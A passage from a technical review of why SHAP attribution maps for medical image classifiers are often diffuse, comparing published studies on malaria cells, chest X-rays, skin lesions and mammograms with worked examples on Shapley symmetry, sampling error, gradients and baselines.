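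Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compare networks more cleanly. They classified microscope images of single blood cells as healthy or infected with malaria, and computed SHAP values with expected gradients. Their three convolutional networks had almost the same cross-validated accuracy: 96.1 percent for ResNet-18, 96.2 for EfficientNet-B0 and 96.3 for MobileNetV3. For one infected cell, the ResNet-18 SHAP map spread over much of the image, while the other two networks' maps were more compact and closer to the parasite. The Grad-CAM maps of ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 looked alike, both concentrated near the parasite.

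The image and the SHAP method were the same, so the difference must come from the trained networks or from random variation in the estimates. Integrated gradients, which is closely related to expected gradients but starts from one fixed baseline image, also gave scattered attributions for ResNet-18, so the choice of background images is a less likely cause. Kanamugire and Djoumessi suggest that the two lighter networks learn more compact features. ResNet-18 has 11.2 million parameters and the others about 4 million each, but the networks also differ in many other ways. Kanamugire and Djoumessi judged the location of the attributions by eye and didn't measure it against parasite outlines.

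They measured faithfulness on 100 images that all three networks had classified correctly. They divided each image into 196 patches and removed or restored them in the order given by each map. SHAP's order beat a random one for all three networks, including ResNet-18. A scattered pixel map can do well on this test if the sum of the values in each patch is roughly right, and the noise that makes the map hard to read may largely cancel out in those sums.

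Even similar methods could disagree about individual pixels. Kanamugire and Djoumessi marked the pixels to which both SHAP and integrated gradients gave high values, and these looked like random speckles. Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which weights feature maps without using gradients, disagreed over larger connected areas, such as the boundary of the parasite. The study didn't compare SHAP with Grad-CAM in this way.

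### Chest X-rays

*SHAMSUL*, by Alam, Hollmén and colleagues (2023), has the most diffuse SHAP regions. They trained a DenseNet-121 on 223,414 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital and compared its attribution maps with radiologists' outlines of ten findings on a separate set of 234 images. They used KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples and set thresholds with Otsu's method. The SHAP region covered almost the entire image on both the X-ray with the highest predicted probability of lung opacity (a hazy area in the lung) and the one with the highest predicted probability of support devices (such as tubes and pacemakers).

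The IoU score hardly penalised SHAP for marking the whole image. A region that covers a whole image has an IoU equal to the fraction of the image inside the outline. On the lung opacity image, SHAP and Grad-CAM both scored 0.23, although Grad-CAM marked a smaller region. On the support devices image, SHAP scored 0.13 and Grad-CAM 0.18.

Alam and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM was the most balanced method across the findings. SHAP failed to produce any useful region for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), an enlarged central chest or lung lesions. Yet its average IoU for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, was 0.301, higher than Grad-CAM's best result for any finding. There were only eight such X-rays. The hit rate, a version of the pointing game, also gives a mixed picture:

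| Finding | Positive images | Classifier AUC | SHAP hit rate | Grad-CAM hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support devices | 107 | 0.89 | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| Lung opacity | 126 | 0.87 | 7.9% | 2.4% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 45 | 0.87 | 17.9% | 15.5% |
| Enlarged heart | 68 | 0.80 | 19.3% | 17.6% |
| Enlarged central chest | 109 | 0.60 | 0% | 16.4% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 80 | 0.53 | 1.3% | 6.3% |
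| Consolidation | 33 | 0.51 | 0% | 6.1% |

SHAP had a higher hit rate than Grad-CAM for the four findings in the table that the classifier recognised well, and a lower one for the three it recognised poorly. This pattern is only suggestive, because every rate is below 20 percent and both methods scored zero for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), despite the classifier's AUC of 0.91. The poor SHAP results for consolidation are less surprising given the classifier's AUC of 0.51 for that finding. It could hardly tell X-rays with consolidation from those without it, so an accurate explanation would not be expected to mark the diseased area.

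Alam and colleagues found no link between a classifier's AUC for a finding and how well the maps located it. This doesn't directly contradict the correlation in the lymph node study, which compares different networks on one disease, whereas Alam and colleagues compare different diseases in one network. The size and shape of the outlines also vary between diseases.

The study attributes some of the stray SHAP regions to KernelSHAP's assumption that features are independent. Another possible cause is the sample count of 1,000, which is less than half of KernelSHAP's default. Otsu's method could also be responsible, since it can turn even a flat map into a region. The study doesn't vary any of these settings, so it can't show which one produced the regions that cover whole X-rays.

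### Skin lesions and mammograms

In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) tested how much Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP maps depend on the trained network. They trained 30 networks to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in close-up photographs of skin. The networks shared the basic Inception design but differed in their training samples and settings. Their average AUC was 0.85.

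The researchers first ran each method twice on the same network and image, then compared the two maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Grad-CAM scored exactly 1, and KernelSHAP averaged 0.92 because it samples its masks at random. Next they replaced the weights of successive layers with random numbers, and SSIM fell by up to 23 percent for Grad-CAM and 17 percent for KernelSHAP.

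Three networks all had an AUC of 0.85, but their maps differed by 20 percent in SSIM on average, for both Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP. Repeating KernelSHAP on the same network produced a smaller change, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the whole difference between networks.

One network classified a melanoma as a harmless mole with 99.6 percent confidence, and its maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. Young and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned a shortcut. Another network with the same AUC classified the lesion correctly. In a different example, all 30 networks mistook a mole for melanoma. The Grad-CAM highlight covered almost the entire lesion, so it didn't show which feature of the mole mattered. The study doesn't measure the overlap between Grad-CAM and SHAP, so it doesn't support a general claim about which is more diffuse.

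SHAP can also disagree with methods that work similarly. Rafferty, Nenutil and Rajan compared KernelSHAP with LIME and RISE on mammograms in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Breast Tumour Classification*. All three methods estimate which regions matter by hiding parts of the image. RISE hides random parts and combines the masks according to the network's output. The classifier, an eight-layer network, correctly labelled 96.43 percent of 56 test images as benign or malignant.

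For each mammogram, the researchers counted the pixels in LIME's six most important segments and took the same number of top pixels from the SHAP and RISE maps. Any two methods shared only 20 to 30 percent of these pixels on average, and all three shared less than 10 percent. Chance alone would produce about 25 percent agreement between two methods if their regions each covered a quarter of the mammogram, but much less if they each covered a twentieth.

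Two radiologists also rated the SHAP maps of ten mammograms from 0 to 3, where 3 meant complete agreement with their own judgement. Neither gave any map a 3. Some maps highlighted the black background next to the breast, which Rafferty and colleagues attribute to unusual breast shapes. The experiment didn't include Grad-CAM, but it shows that SHAP maps can disagree with radiologists' judgement, not only with methods based on feature maps.

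### Possible reasons for the different results

The studies differ in several respects at once:

| Study | Target | SHAP method | Classifier performance | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa da Silva | Tumour tissue, sometimes the whole patch | DeepSHAP | AUC 0.97 to 0.99 | SHAP overlaps with Grad-CAM++ |
| Asare and colleagues | Polyps, about 16% of the image | Expected gradients | About 98% of test polyps recognised by ResNet-50 | SHAP much less localised |
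| Alelyani and colleagues | Brain tumours | Not stated | 98.93% accuracy | SHAP described as diffuse |
| Kanamugire and Djoumessi | Parasites in single cells | Expected gradients | About 96% accuracy | Spread depends on the network |
| Alam and colleagues | Ten chest findings of varied size | KernelSHAP | Average AUC 0.76 | Some SHAP regions cover the image |
| Young and colleagues | Skin lesions | KernelSHAP | Average AUC 0.85 | Both methods vary between networks |
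| Rafferty and colleagues | Breast masses | KernelSHAP | 96.43% accuracy | SHAP, LIME and RISE disagree |

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a compact SHAP map. The polyp classifier recognised nearly every test polyp, yet most of its SHAP weight lay outside the polyps. Young and colleagues also measured large differences between the maps of equally accurate networks, and the malaria example supports the same conclusion. It is less certain that low accuracy makes SHAP maps diffuse. The chest X-ray results fit that idea, but they come from one network, and the findings it detects least accurately also differ in other ways from those it detects most accurately.

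Lesion size may plausibly explain the contrast between the lymph node and polyp results. When a tumour fills a patch, even scattered SHAP values mostly fall inside it, whereas a typical polyp covers only a sixth of the image. Alam and colleagues also noticed that heat maps often missed small outlined areas on their worst-scoring X-rays. But large outlines also raise the overlap expected by chance, so a higher IoU doesn't prove that SHAP works better on large lesions. Testing this would require comparing lesions of different sizes within one dataset and subtracting the chance level for each.

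There is even less evidence about contrast. Stained malaria parasites stand out from the surrounding cell, but the ResNet-18 SHAP map was scattered. Polyps often resemble the bowel wall in colour, which could make them harder to isolate, but Asare and colleagues didn't sort their images by contrast. Alelyani and colleagues credit their noise removal with making Grad-CAM maps clearer, but they show no corresponding comparison for SHAP.

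None of the seven studies applied two SHAP methods to the same classifier, so the effect of the estimator can't be separated from the other differences between the studies. Pixel-level maps appear among both the good and the poor results. Using image segments instead of pixels doesn't guarantee a compact region, since KernelSHAP on mammograms used segments and still marked some of the background.

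The baseline may also matter. Costa da Silva used only tumour-free patches for the baseline, so features common to tumour patches and healthy tissue could largely cancel out, which would help concentrate the map on the tumour. Rerunning DeepSHAP on the same networks and patches with a mixed background would test this.

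## Diffuse maps that reflect how the classifier uses the image

A SHAP map can cover most of an image even if the software computes every Shapley value exactly. This is because, under the symmetry axiom, parts of the image that affect the classifier's output in the same way receive equal attribution. If there are many such parts, each receives very little.

### Redundant and joint evidence

Suppose a scan contains ten lesion patches, and a classifier outputs 1 for disease and 0 otherwise. If any one patch is enough for the diagnosis, the first patch added in each ordering raises the output by 1 and the other nine leave it unchanged. Each patch comes first in a tenth of the orderings, so its Shapley value is 0.1. If the classifier needs all ten patches, only the last one added raises the output. Each patch comes last in a tenth of the orderings, so its value is again 0.1.

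Each of $k$ patches gets a Shapley value of $1/k$ both when the evidence is redundant, so any one patch suffices, and when it is joint, so all of them are required. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021) derive the redundant case in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*. The joint case follows from a general rule in *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) that if a gain requires every member of a group, the Shapley value splits it equally among them. With ten patches, each also gets $1/10$ if the classifier needs at least five of them, or if each patch adds a tenth to the output.

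| Rule for ten patches | Gain from showing one patch alone | Loss from hiding one patch | Shapley value of each patch | Interaction of each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.11 |
| At least five needed | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All ten needed | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Each adds a tenth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

All four rules give the same SHAP map. Testing the classifier on one patch alone and on the complete image with one patch hidden would distinguish them. Each test takes only one extra run per patch.

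The last column shows the Shapley interaction index, which measures how much one patch's effect changes when another is already visible, averaged over the possible sets of other visible patches. It is negative for redundant evidence and positive for joint evidence. But according to *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020), the index can be zero for "at least five" rules even though the patches interact.

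Patches with equal SHAP values can also differ in how much the output changes when each is removed. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example $f=x_1+2x_2x_3$, with all three features at 1 and a baseline of 0. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 1, but removing the first lowers the output by 1, while removing either of the others lowers it by 2. The paper proposes giving the second and third features a single shared value. On a scan, this would mean colouring patches that are needed together as one unit, so the map would not rank the patches within it.

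A map can also be diffuse because of the images rather than the classifier. If the replacements for hidden regions have to fit the visible parts, as in Lundberg and Lee's original definition, a region that the network ignores can get credit because it helps to predict one that the network uses. For example, fluid in one lung makes fluid in the other more likely. *MinShap* (2026) shows the effect with three measurements in a chain, where the first influences the second, the second influences the third, and only the third influences the outcome directly. The first two add nothing once the third is known, but their Shapley values are 1/3 and 5/6, out of a total of 3. Software that fills hidden regions with black or blur doesn't produce this spread.

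### Single pixels in a large lesion

Ten adjacent patches with a SHAP value of 0.1 each still form a compact region. The map becomes diffuse when the patches lie far apart or cover much of the image. The values become tiny when each pixel is treated as a separate feature.

Teneggi and colleagues studied blood smears of 1,200 by 1,600 pixels, in which a single malaria-infected cell makes the whole image positive. Suppose a smear contains six infected cells of 5,000 pixels each, and the classifier recognises a cell only if all its pixels are visible. The classifier then needs every pixel of a cell, but only one of the six cells. All 30,000 pixels play equivalent roles, so each gets 1/30,000 of the rise in the output. In the published example, the DeepSHAP and expected gradients maps look empty. Teneggi and colleagues explain that the maps contain values, but individual pixels are too small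 to see in such large images.

Their own method, h-Shap, divides the image into quadrants and computes exact Shapley values for the four, which takes 16 runs of the classifier. It discards quadrants with values at or below a threshold and divides the rest again, down to a chosen minimum size. On 112 correctly flagged smears, it located the infected cells more accurately than the other SHAP methods. The final map gives every remaining region the same value, so it can't show whether the network relied on one cell more than another. The map also broke down when regions were only 5 by 5 pixels, because each contained too little of a cell for the network to recognise it.

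### Diseases that cover much of the image

Widespread lung disease can produce the same pattern on a larger scale. Suppose a chest X-ray has 196 patches, and haze covers 80 of them across both lungs. If the classifier treats these 80 patches alike and ignores the rest, each hazy patch gets 1/80 of the rise in the output, and the heart, shoulders and background get zero. The map is wide but still follows the outline of the disease. This equal sharing can't explain positive values scattered over the shoulders.

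In a photograph of the retina, the disease may appear as many small bleeds. One classifier might report diabetic eye disease if it finds a single bleed, and another might report severe disease only if it finds at least 20. For a photograph with 40 similar bleeds, each bleed has an exact SHAP value of 1/40 in both cases. A doctor can't tell from the map whether one fewer bleed would change the second classifier's grade.

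Brain atrophy, or loss of brain tissue, may have no distinct lesion. A classifier could add up slight thinning in many places, and each place would then get a small SHAP value. It could also compare the width of the brain's fluid-filled spaces with the width of the skull. This requires several edges to be visible at once, so SHAP would also assign some of the attribution to the edges of a healthy skull. These highlights would correctly reflect how the classifier uses the image, even though a radiologist would find nothing wrong there.

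Grad-CAM maps show this kind of spread too. In a network with average pooling and a linear head, Grad-CAM marks every feature-map cell that supports the diagnosis. If such a network's Grad-CAM map is truly compact while its SHAP map is diffuse, widespread disease alone doesn't explain the difference.

#### Uniform tumour tissue

Some of the lymph node images in Costa da Silva's study consist entirely of tumour with a uniform texture. LIME gave low weights on these images, while SHAP and Grad-CAM++ kept larger values. Costa da Silva argues that LIME distributes its weights evenly because no region stands out, and that SHAP doesn't share this limitation because it has direct access to the network's internal calculations.

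The explanation of LIME is plausible, but the exemption for SHAP conflicts with the symmetry axiom, which requires interchangeable regions to have equal exact Shapley values. Access to the network's internals changes how the software estimates those values but doesn't change the correct values.

The larger SHAP values have a simpler explanation. Suppose ten tumour regions are interchangeable and any one suffices. If each region is visible in half of LIME's masks, and all masks count equally, the weight of a region is the difference between the average output with it and without it:

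$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{9}}\right)=\frac{1}{512}\approx0.002.$$

Almost every mask leaves some tumour visible, so LIME rarely records a change in the output. It also normally gives more weight to masks that hide little, which makes each region's value even smaller. SHAP gives each region 0.1, about 50 times as much as LIME does, because its values must sum to the full rise in the output, but both maps are perfectly even.

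A real SHAP map of uniform tumour could still be uneven, because the network may rely on the centre of the patch and DeepSHAP only approximates the Shapley values. Costa da Silva doesn't report how spread out the maps were for the uniform images, so the study doesn't show whether the SHAP maps of those images were more concentrated than the LIME maps.

### Texture and other image-wide cues

Some classifiers use cues that have no particular location. A well-studied example is predicting patients' self-reported race from X-rays, which radiologists generally consider impossible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks on three large collections of chest X-rays and reached AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99 on test images from the same collections. This matters for diagnosis because a disease classifier could use race as a shortcut.

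The researchers drew Grad-CAM maps for the race classifier, covered the highlighted regions and tested the classifier again. The AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. An earlier version of the paper, *Reading Race* (2021), reports a smaller fall, with the AUC still above 0.86. Even 0.67 is better than chance, so the highlighted regions did not contain all the evidence, though a fall that large would mean they contained a good deal of it.

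*Reading Race* also describes a test in which the researchers cut each X-ray into a 3 by 3 grid and trained new networks. Removing any one of the nine squares left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks that saw only one square reached the following AUCs:

| Row of the X-ray | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Centre | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

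These numbers show that much of the information in the images is redundant, but they don't measure how any single network uses it. A network trained on whole X-rays might learn to use only the top row, and its exact SHAP map would then be fairly compact. The occlusion test is more direct because it changes the input of the original network. Gichoya and colleagues used Grad-CAM, not SHAP, so their study supports the idea that image-wide cues exist but doesn't show how those cues would appear in a SHAP map. They describe their saliency maps as "non-contributory" because no region consistently accounted for the predictions.

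The experiments did not narrow the race signal down to one location or one level of image detail. Networks still predicted race well from X-rays filtered so heavily that only fine texture remained and the radiologists could no longer recognise them as X-rays. If a fine texture runs through the whole image and a network with average pooling adds up its traces, the Grad-CAM map is nearly flat before rescaling. Rescaling can then create a misleading hot spot. If the map's cells range from 0.95 to 1.00 and the software rescales them to run from 0 to 1, the strongest cell looks red and the weakest looks blank, although they differ by only 5 percent.

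*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes racial cues as diffuse and cites earlier work that predicted race from the grey-level histogram alone, which counts the pixels at each brightness but does not record where they are. If a classifier used only the histogram, two pixels of equal brightness would get the same SHAP value wherever they were in the image, provided they had the same baseline value. For example, if a classifier outputs the average brightness of 50,176 pixels, a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 gets a SHAP value of 0.000016 against a black baseline. The SHAP map would be a faint copy of the X-ray in which the bright ribs stand out, and a reader could easily conclude by mistake that the classifier had examined the ribs.

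Cues spread across the whole image may be spread unevenly. Sutariya and Petersen trained DenseNet-121 to diagnose chest diseases, then measured how well its internal features predicted race. On X-rays from another hospital, the AUC for race was 0.623. Training and testing on images cropped to a box around the lungs lowered it to 0.593, while the AUC for diagnosis barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. Blanking everything outside the lungs lowered the AUC for race to 0.566, but also lowered the AUC for diagnosis to 0.696. On X-rays from the training hospital, neither change made much difference to race prediction. Some of the cues therefore seem to lie outside the lungs, but others remain when that area is removed.

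Other studies have traced race prediction to more specific features. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found the strongest Grad-CAM responses in fat under the skin and in image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images but fell when they cropped tightly around it. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes much of a chest X-ray classifier's success to how hospitals acquired the images, whereas Gichoya and colleagues judged such factors insufficient. A cue that looks diffuse may be a mixture of several local ones, and a SHAP map that averages over them would not separate them.

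### Training a classifier to use fewer patches

If the spread comes from the classifier, one response is to train a classifier that concentrates its evidence. SAP-ViT, the Self-Attributing Patch Vision Transformer of Zhang and colleagues, gives each patch token $e_i$ in the last layer a weight $\alpha_i$. The weights are positive and sum to 1. The score for class $c$ is

$$y_c=b_c+\sum_i\alpha_i\,W_c^{\top}e_i,$$

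where $W_c$ and $b_c$ belong to the final linear layer. Training penalises the entropy of the weights, so the network gains by putting most of its weight on a few tokens. If the weights stay fixed and an absent token counts as zero, each term in the sum is that token's exact Shapley value, just as for cells in a network with average pooling.

These terms do not yet give locations in the image, because attention mixes information between patches. SAP-ViT therefore takes the tokens with the largest weights and uses a second network to estimate what each one absorbed from its surroundings. It compares each estimate with every input patch and sums the similarities to form the map. Zhang and colleagues call the result an approximate attribution, not a measurement of cause. Part of the second network's training rewards estimates that resemble the token's own patch, and this may itself favour compact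 maps.

SAP-ViT was compared with explanations of an ordinary vision transformer on four image collections. The scores below are the insertion area minus the deletion area, so higher is better. Attention rollout traces attention through the layers.

| Method | Brain tumour MRI | COVID X-ray | Pneumonia X-ray | Breast ultrasound | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-ViT | 0.333 | 0.228 | 0.130 | 0.171 | 0.216 |
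| LIME | 0.138 | 0.121 | 0.248 | 0.066 | 0.143 |
| Attention rollout | 0.183 | 0.143 | 0.136 | 0.067 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.117 | 0.055 | 0.187 | 0.163 | 0.131 |
| SHAP | 0.089 | 0.068 | 0.076 | −0.013 | 0.055 |

SAP-ViT has the best score on three of the four collections, although its lead over Grad-CAM on ultrasound is smaller than the variation between runs. It also classified more images correctly than the ordinary transformer on all four, so the concentration didn't reduce accuracy here. But its map explains a different network from the other maps, so some of the difference in scores may come from how the two networks respond to missing patches. SHAP's low scores suggest that scattered evidence doesn't fully explain its scattered maps.

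Pneumonia was the exception, with SAP-ViT behind LIME, Grad-CAM and attention rollout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the evidence for pneumonia covers too much of the X-ray for a few patches to represent it. To check this, they measured how evenly texture spreads over up to 500 images from each collection:

| Collection | Normalised entropy | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Breast ultrasound | 0.705 | 0.488 |
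| Brain tumour MRI | 0.901 | 0.476 |
| COVID X-ray | 0.949 | 0.333 |
| Pneumonia X-ray | 0.953 | 0.322 |

The pneumonia X-rays have the most even texture, which fits the explanation. But the COVID X-rays are almost as even, and SAP-ViT had the best score there. Texture is also weak evidence of which parts of an X-ray reveal the disease, and Zhang and colleagues call the analysis inconclusive. Another of their experiments further weakens the explanation. Removing the entropy penalty lowered SAP-ViT's score on pneumonia from 0.130 to 0.054, so the penalty helped even there. A milder penalty might still have done better than either setting.

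SAP-ViT can't explain a classifier that a hospital already uses, because it replaces that classifier with a new one. If an X-ray shows 40 similar patches of disease, the penalty encourages the network to rely on a few of them, and the map leaves out the rest. The map also selects tokens by $\alpha_i$, which is the same for every diagnosis, so a brain scan gets the same map for glioma and meningioma. A highlighted patch could count against the predicted tumour type.

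### Replacing the Shapley rule

Another option keeps the classifier and changes how the credit is divided. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, use the least core, another idea from cooperative game theory. As far as possible, it gives every group of players at least as much as the group achieves alone. If $x_i$ is the credit of player $i$ and the output with no players is zero, the values solve

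$$\min_{x,\;\varepsilon\ge0}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N),\qquad\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }S\subseteq N.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the largest shortfall for any group. The method targets what Nagarajan and colleagues call contextual distractors, regions that lower the class score when added to the rest of the image. A distractor may still raise the score when little else is visible, so its Shapley value can be positive.

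For example, take two lesion patches, A and B, and a scanner mark, M. The class score is 1 with either patch alone, 6 with both patches, 2 with the mark alone, 3 with the mark and one patch, and 5 with all three. Adding the mark first or second raises the score by 2, and adding it last lowers the score by 1, so its Shapley value is 1. In the least core, A and B together must get at least $6-\varepsilon$ and the mark at least $2-\varepsilon$, but the three values must sum to 5. The smallest possible $\varepsilon$ is therefore 1.5, which leaves 0.5 for the mark.

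Nagarajan and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of animals. They added a red marker to all the dog pictures and 30 percent of the cat pictures, then trained a ResNet-50 to recognise dogs, cats and birds. They selected cat pictures in which the marker raised the cat score when little of the cat was visible and lowered that score when the evidence for a cat was strong. For the ResNet-50, a marker patch had an average Shapley value of 0.220 and an average least-core value of 0.041. For a vision transformer, the values were 0.419 and −0.221.

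They found a similar difference for 354 naturally occurring distractors in ImageNet photographs, where the average total credit was 2.34 with Shapley values and 1.26 with the least core. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire to other strong evidence lowered the stove score from 9.00 to 7.80, yet the fire got a credit of 3.60 with Shapley values and 0.85 with the least core. The researchers chose only regions whose effect changed sign, so the results don't show how common such regions are, and none of the images were medical.

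The least core doesn't make the map of a widespread disease more compact. If any one of ten patches is enough for the classifier, the least core's only solution gives each patch 0.1, the same as SHAP. If the classifier needs all ten, any division without negative values is allowed, including one that gives everything to a single patch. Nagarajan and colleagues' tests on ImageNet photographs use the most even division, which here is again 0.1 each. The shortfall $\varepsilon$ distinguishes the two cases, at 0.9 for redundant patches and 0 for jointly needed ones, but a heat map doesn't display it.

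Calculating the least core involves a constraint for every possible group of patches. With 64 patches, there are about 18 quintillion groups, and the marker experiment sampled 6,400 of them. The least core also does not satisfy all the Shapley axioms. With the most even division, it loses linearity, so the map for the average of two classifiers need not be the average of their maps. Linearity also connects SHAP values for pixels to those for feature-map cells, and through them to Grad-CAM, so a least-core map of pixels lacks this connection.

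## Diffuse maps produced by the SHAP calculation

A SHAP map can be diffuse even if the classifier relies on one compact lesion, because the calculation can give large values to pixels that have little effect on the prediction. Too few samples and noisy gradients cause random errors, which differ from run to run. An unsuitable baseline, or masked images that make the network's output unreliable, cause systematic errors, which a longer run does not remove.

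### Too few samples for the number of players

KernelSHAP estimates its values from a random selection of masked images, and chance patterns in that selection can look like real effects. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 whenever a lesion is visible and 0 otherwise, and the program runs it on 20 masked images, ten of which show the lesion. A patch of healthy shoulder is visible in six of those ten and in four of the other ten. The average output is 0.6 when the shoulder is visible and 0.4 when it is masked, so the shoulder seems to contribute 0.2 even though the classifier ignores it.

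KernelSHAP's regression can usually separate the shoulder from the lesion because it fits the values of all players together. But if there are far fewer masks than players, many different maps fit the recorded outputs equally well. Interactions between regions also act like noise, since the regression approximates them with a plain sum. Teneggi and colleagues point out that the usual approximations of Shapley values for images have no accuracy guarantee when the classifier is run only a few times.

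When each pixel is a separate player, small estimation errors can dominate the map. For example, suppose a 224 by 224 pixel image contains a lesion of 502 pixels, or 1 percent of the area. If the lesion raises the class score by 6 and the rest of the image contributes nothing, each lesion pixel has a true value of about 0.012. If every pixel's estimate also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the average absolute error is 0.008. The absolute attributions then add up to about 396 over the 49,674 pixels outside the lesion and 6.6 over those inside it, so the lesion gets only 1.6 percent of the total.

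Summing the values within each of 196 square patches makes the lesion stand out much more clearly from the error. The lesion fills about two patches, which get 3 each, while the errors of the 256 pixels in a patch largely cancel out, leaving a standard deviation of 0.16. Taking more samples also helps, but the error falls only with the square root of their number, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many samples.

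| Players and samples | Absolute weight in lesion | Absolute weight elsewhere | Lesion's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 6.6 | 396 | 1.6% |
| Pixels, 100 times the samples | 6.0 | 40 | 13% |
| 196 patches | 6.0 | 25 | 19.5% |
| 196 patches, 100 times the samples | 6.0 | 2.5 | 71% |

Summing pixel values into patches requires no further runs of the classifier, and here it raises the lesion's share more than using a hundred times as many samples does. Keeping only positive pixel values, as in a comparison with Grad-CAM, raises that share to just 3 percent, because half of the errors are positive. The benefit of patches depends on the errors being independent, since errors that were the same for every pixel in a patch would not cancel when summed.

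Too few samples don't always produce speckle. With the partition method, a small lesion can instead colour an unsplit rectangle many times its size.

### Noisy gradients

Expected gradients relies on the rate at which the output changes with each pixel, and this rate can fluctuate wildly even where the output is almost smooth. Consider a classifier with a single pixel and the output

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x).$$

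As the pixel value $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by about 1, with a ripple that never shifts it by more than 0.01. But the gradient is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which swings between −9 and 11. Its average over the whole path is about 1, which is the correct attribution. SHAP averages over 200 random points by default, which still leaves a standard error of about 0.5.

DeepSHAP works with differences between activations rather than gradients, but its maps can be speckled too. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built a network by hand that counts the pixels of several colours and identifies the most common colour, so they knew which pixels mattered and that pixels of the same colour mattered equally. DeepSHAP located the relevant pixels well but often gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

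Averaging makes gradient maps more stable, but not necessarily more faithful. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* tests this with a ResNet-50 on ten collections of medical images. It compares ordinary integrated gradients, which is related to expected gradients but uses one fixed baseline, with a version averaged over five noisy copies of the image. The averaged version had lower sensitivity, a measure of how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, on all ten collections. The improvement ranged from small (0.658 to 0.592 on blood cells) to large (0.342 to 0.156 on one set of CT slices), with wide variation between images. But the insertion area, which measures faithfulness, rose on only four collections. The averaged version also used 125 gradient calculations per map instead of 50, so some of the added stability may come from the extra computation.

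Repeating the calculation on a slightly degraded image is another way to expose an unstable map. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues lowered the contrast of skin images, compressed them as JPEG files or added speckle noise. They tested integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which DeepSHAP extends, but not SHAP itself. Lowering the contrast reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 91 to 90 percent. The structural similarity between the maps from before and after the change was 0.52 for integrated gradients, 0.73 for DeepLIFT and 0.92 for Grad-CAM.

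Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably accounts for some of its stability. Some of the change in the other maps may be legitimate, because lowering the contrast alters the difference between each pixel and the baseline. JPEG compression and speckle noise reduced the network's accuracy to 77 and 73 percent, respectively, so changes in those maps partly reflect changes in how the network responded to the images.

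### An unsuitable baseline

A black baseline can move credit from a dark sign of disease, such as the strip of air beside a collapsed lung, to bright healthy tissue. Suppose the class score is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses, as in the earlier rib example, and the strip has a negative weight because darkness there supports the diagnosis. In a healthy version of the same X-ray, lung tissue with a brightness of 0.35 fills the strip.

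| Pixel | Brightness | Weight | SHAP value, black baseline | SHAP value, healthy version as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip of air | 0.05 | −3 | −0.15 | 0.90 |
| Rib | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 |

With the black baseline, the rib supports the diagnosis and the strip of air counts slightly against it. Using the healthy version as the baseline reverses this, because only the strip differs between the two images. Both calculations are exact, so more samples would not make their results agree more closely.

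Even a small mismatch between the baseline and the background can scatter attribution values over an image. The artificial images in *AttributionLab* have a dark grey background, with a brightness of 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. Integrated gradients failed the study's accuracy test with a black baseline but passed with a baseline of the same grey. Background pixels that match the baseline get exactly zero, but with a black baseline they can all get non-zero values.

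*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains a further problem with methods that blend the image with the baseline. Blends close to black look unlike any training image, so training has not constrained the network's gradients on them. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) reviews several comparisons, including one on brain images, in which the attributions depended on the baseline. One of these comparisons found a black baseline unreliable and recommended choosing the baseline to suit the task.

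*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on three kinds of medical image. One was manometry, which records pressure along the oesophagus as a coloured image. In these images, disease can appear as an absence of pressure, which a baseline of zeros resembles. The researchers also trained a generator to produce a healthy version of each patient's image to use as the baseline. The table gives the percentage of attribution that fell outside the experts' outlines.

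| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85 | 92 | 65 |
| Blurred image | 89 | 87 | 81 |
| Random noise | 92 | 94 | 82 |
| 50 training images | 83 | 92 | 75 |
| 50 normal training images | 82 | 92 | 74 |
| Generated healthy version | 75 | 85 | 60 |

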